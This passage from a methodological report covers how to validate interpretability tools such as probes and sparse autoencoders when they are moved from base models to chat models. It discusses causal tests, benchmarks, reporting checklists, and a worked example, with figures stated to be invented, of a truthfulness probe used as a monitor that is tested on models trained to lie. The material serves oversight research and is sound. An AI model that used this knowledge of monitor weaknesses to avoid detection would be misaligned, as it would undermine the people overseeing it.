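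A causal test can also miss a real cause, because other components may compensate when one is changed. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy a name to complete sentences such as "John gave an apple to". When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the main heads alone, the effect was 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When they also kept later components from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. So a base model's refusal direction may still matter in a chat model even if removing it there does little.

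### Fresh data, natural behaviour and published failures

Testing a probe on new data shows whether it has learned the phrasing of one collection of prompts. The cutoff should be chosen before the test, and Tsatsos advises recalibrating it on each new dataset. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the examples should be a random or complete sample, including cases where the tool fails.

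A tool for auditing ordinary chat models should also pass a test such as CHIVE, which uses natural behaviour, because fine-tuning can leave traces that make planted behaviours too easy to find.

Finally, researchers need to publish failures. Suppose 20 teams test a useless tool, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, and if only teams with positive results publish, the tool appears to work. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for negative results, replications and partial results that don't fit into a paper. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results hard to compare.

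These are the tests that each claim requires:

| Test | Reusing a fitted tool | Recommending a method | Asserting a fact about a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model in its chat template | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the deployed version |
| Native tool | Yes | No, a refitted tool is native | No |
| Control directions or tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline without internal access | Yes | Yes | To show what the tool added |
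| Causal test | For steering | For steering and attribution | If the fact concerns a cause |
| Several families and recipes | No | Yes | No |
| Fresh data, cutoff reset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural behaviour | If the tool will be used on it | Yes | Yes |
| Side effects | For steering | For steering | If the causal test could disrupt other abilities |
| Publication of failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

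### A truthfulness probe as a monitor

Suppose a company fits a truthfulness probe on a base model with 2,000 short statements. It wants to use the probe, without refitting, to flag false sentences in the chat model's answers. The results below are invented, and scores are AUCs unless the table gives another unit.

| Test | Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, held-out statements | 0.96 | The base model's activations separate true from false statements |
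| Chat model, same statements as plain text | 0.95 (native 0.96) | The probe survives the change in weights |
| Chat model, statements in the assistant's turn | 0.84 (native 0.94) | The probe works in the template, but refitting would be better |
| Directions fitted to random labels | 0.47–0.53 | The 0.84 does not come from the fitting procedure alone |
| Models trained to lie about one topic | 0.93 | The probe detects this kind of planted lie |
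| Fact-checked answers to real questions | 0.74 (native 0.80) | The probe has some information about natural errors |
| Same answers, text classifier | 0.66 | The probe does better than word counts |
| Same answers, language model reading the transcript | 0.83 alone, 0.83 with the probe | The probe adds nothing to a good reader |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 60% of the possible shift (random 1%) | The direction can change the model's TRUE or FALSE judgments |
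| Refitted probes in eight other families | Better than word counts in seven | Refitting the probe is a reasonable method to recommend |

If the company stopped after the second row, it would have a nearly perfect transfer result but no evidence about the chat model in normal use. In the template, the probe recovers (0.84 − 0.5)/(0.94 − 0.5) = 77% of the native probe's AUC above chance, or 64% of its separation. The company could run the base model on the same templated text to find out whether the template or the tuning is responsible. A similar drop in the base model would suggest that the template is.

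The probe's score may fall from 0.93 on planted lies to 0.74 on natural errors because the model represents the two differently, not because the probe transfers poorly. A model trained to lie may still represent its answer as false, while a model that makes an ordinary mistake may represent its answer as true. Even a perfect probe of that representation would then miss the mistake. The company's probe could therefore be usable for detecting lies but poor at detecting errors, which are what most of its customers would encounter.

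The cutoff also needs checking. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.74 means that the average scores for true and false answers are 0.91 standard deviations apart. If the base model's cutoff flags 40% of the chat model's true answers, it also catches 74% of the false ones. Moving the cutoff to flag only 10% of true answers means it catches only 36% of false ones. With that cutoff, if 50 of 1,000 answers are false, the monitor catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 95 true answers, so only about one flag in six is correct.

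The company can honestly offer the probe as a low-compute first filter for conversations that no stronger model will read. It can't claim that the probe reliably detects false answers, or that the model "knew" a flagged answer was false. The steering result doesn't support the second claim either, because it shows the effect of adding the direction, not why the model gave a particular answer.

### What benchmarks and reporting standards cover

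*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides shared tasks, metrics and public leaderboards for two kinds of method. One track tests how well a method finds circuits, and the other tests how well it finds the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. Both tracks use activation patching, which is a causal test, and a private test set provides fresh data. In the second track, SAE features did no better than individual neurons.

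The circuit track scores faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. One metric is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Another is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, which also penalises a circuit that does better than the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark to compare new methods.

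MIB's language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small) are all base models. Its tasks also have short, fixed answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, unlike most answers in a conversation. A natural extension would be to add the instruction-tuned versions of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

*SAEBench* (2025) evaluates SAEs on more than reconstruction error. It tests how well a few features can detect a concept, how accurate automatic feature descriptions are, and whether features can be used to remove knowledge from a model. It also measures feature absorption, where a feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept because another feature represents them instead. A score applies to the model the SAE was tested on, so anyone choosing an SAE for a chat model should check which model that was.

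Individual studies, such as those by Da Silva and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues, currently cover chat models better than MIB does.

The closest thing to a reporting standard from 2026 is Joshi and colleagues' Interpretability Claims Checklist. It asks researchers to state

1. what they measured,
2. which of the three levels of evidence their method provides,
3. which level their claim requires,
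4. whether the two match,
5. which alternative explanations remain,
6. what they varied to test robustness, and
7. where the claim applies and where it stops.

None of the items is about instruction tuning, but the last would expose many unsupported claims that a tool works on another kind of model. After its first test, the company would have to write "this base model, short statements, plain text".

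Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supports. That figure is uncertain because language models labelled the claims. Seven models given the same instructions produced rates from 34% to 66%, and their agreement on the strength of each claim fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

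Other proposals have a similar gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to state the assumptions behind a causal conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that there is still no standardised evaluation and proposes five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Transfer from a base model to its tuned version is not one of the five, although a broad reading of stability could include it.

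### Cost, access and exploratory work

Testing probes this thoroughly doesn't seem to require a large budget. Tsatsos, an independent researcher with a small grant, tested 12 models with native probes, text classifiers, a second dataset and control directions. Testing natural behaviour takes more resources, but not a prohibitive amount. One CHIVE investigation needs between 180 and 480 answers from the target model.

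The objection is stronger for SAEs, because training a native SAE can take hundreds of millions of tokens. Training the existing SAE briefly on the chat model's activations provides a reference with less compute, and steering with the selected features doesn't require a native SAE. Large steering studies also take a lot of compute. Da Silva and colleagues used only 50 word pairs per task because of their computing budget, which is a reasonable compromise when the differences are large.

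Testing a reused tool requires only the base model and the final tuned version, and many developers of open models release both. The checkpoints in between are needed only to support a claim about which training stage caused a change. With a closed model, outsiders can't read the activations, so they can't use or test the tool, and they should not extend results from open models to the closed one. The developer can run the tests internally, but everyone else then has to rely on its report.

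The most important worry is that standards could discourage exploratory work. A researcher who notices an odd feature in a base model shouldn't have to test for it in eight model families before reporting it. Lan and colleagues think the field benefited from its informal start, and they want minimal guidelines that serve as "guides, not doctrines". They also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploration or make publication harder.

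The tests become necessary only when someone claims that a tool is reliable. Before that, researchers need only say which model and prompts a result comes from. But other people may make the stronger claim later. For example, a base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss on Mistral's chat model, and Tsatsos cites this as evidence of transfer. He explains the measure but leaves out the original researchers' warning that its baseline is unrealistic. Exploratory results are therefore most useful when their main limitation appears next to the headline number, where someone who copies the number is likely to see it.
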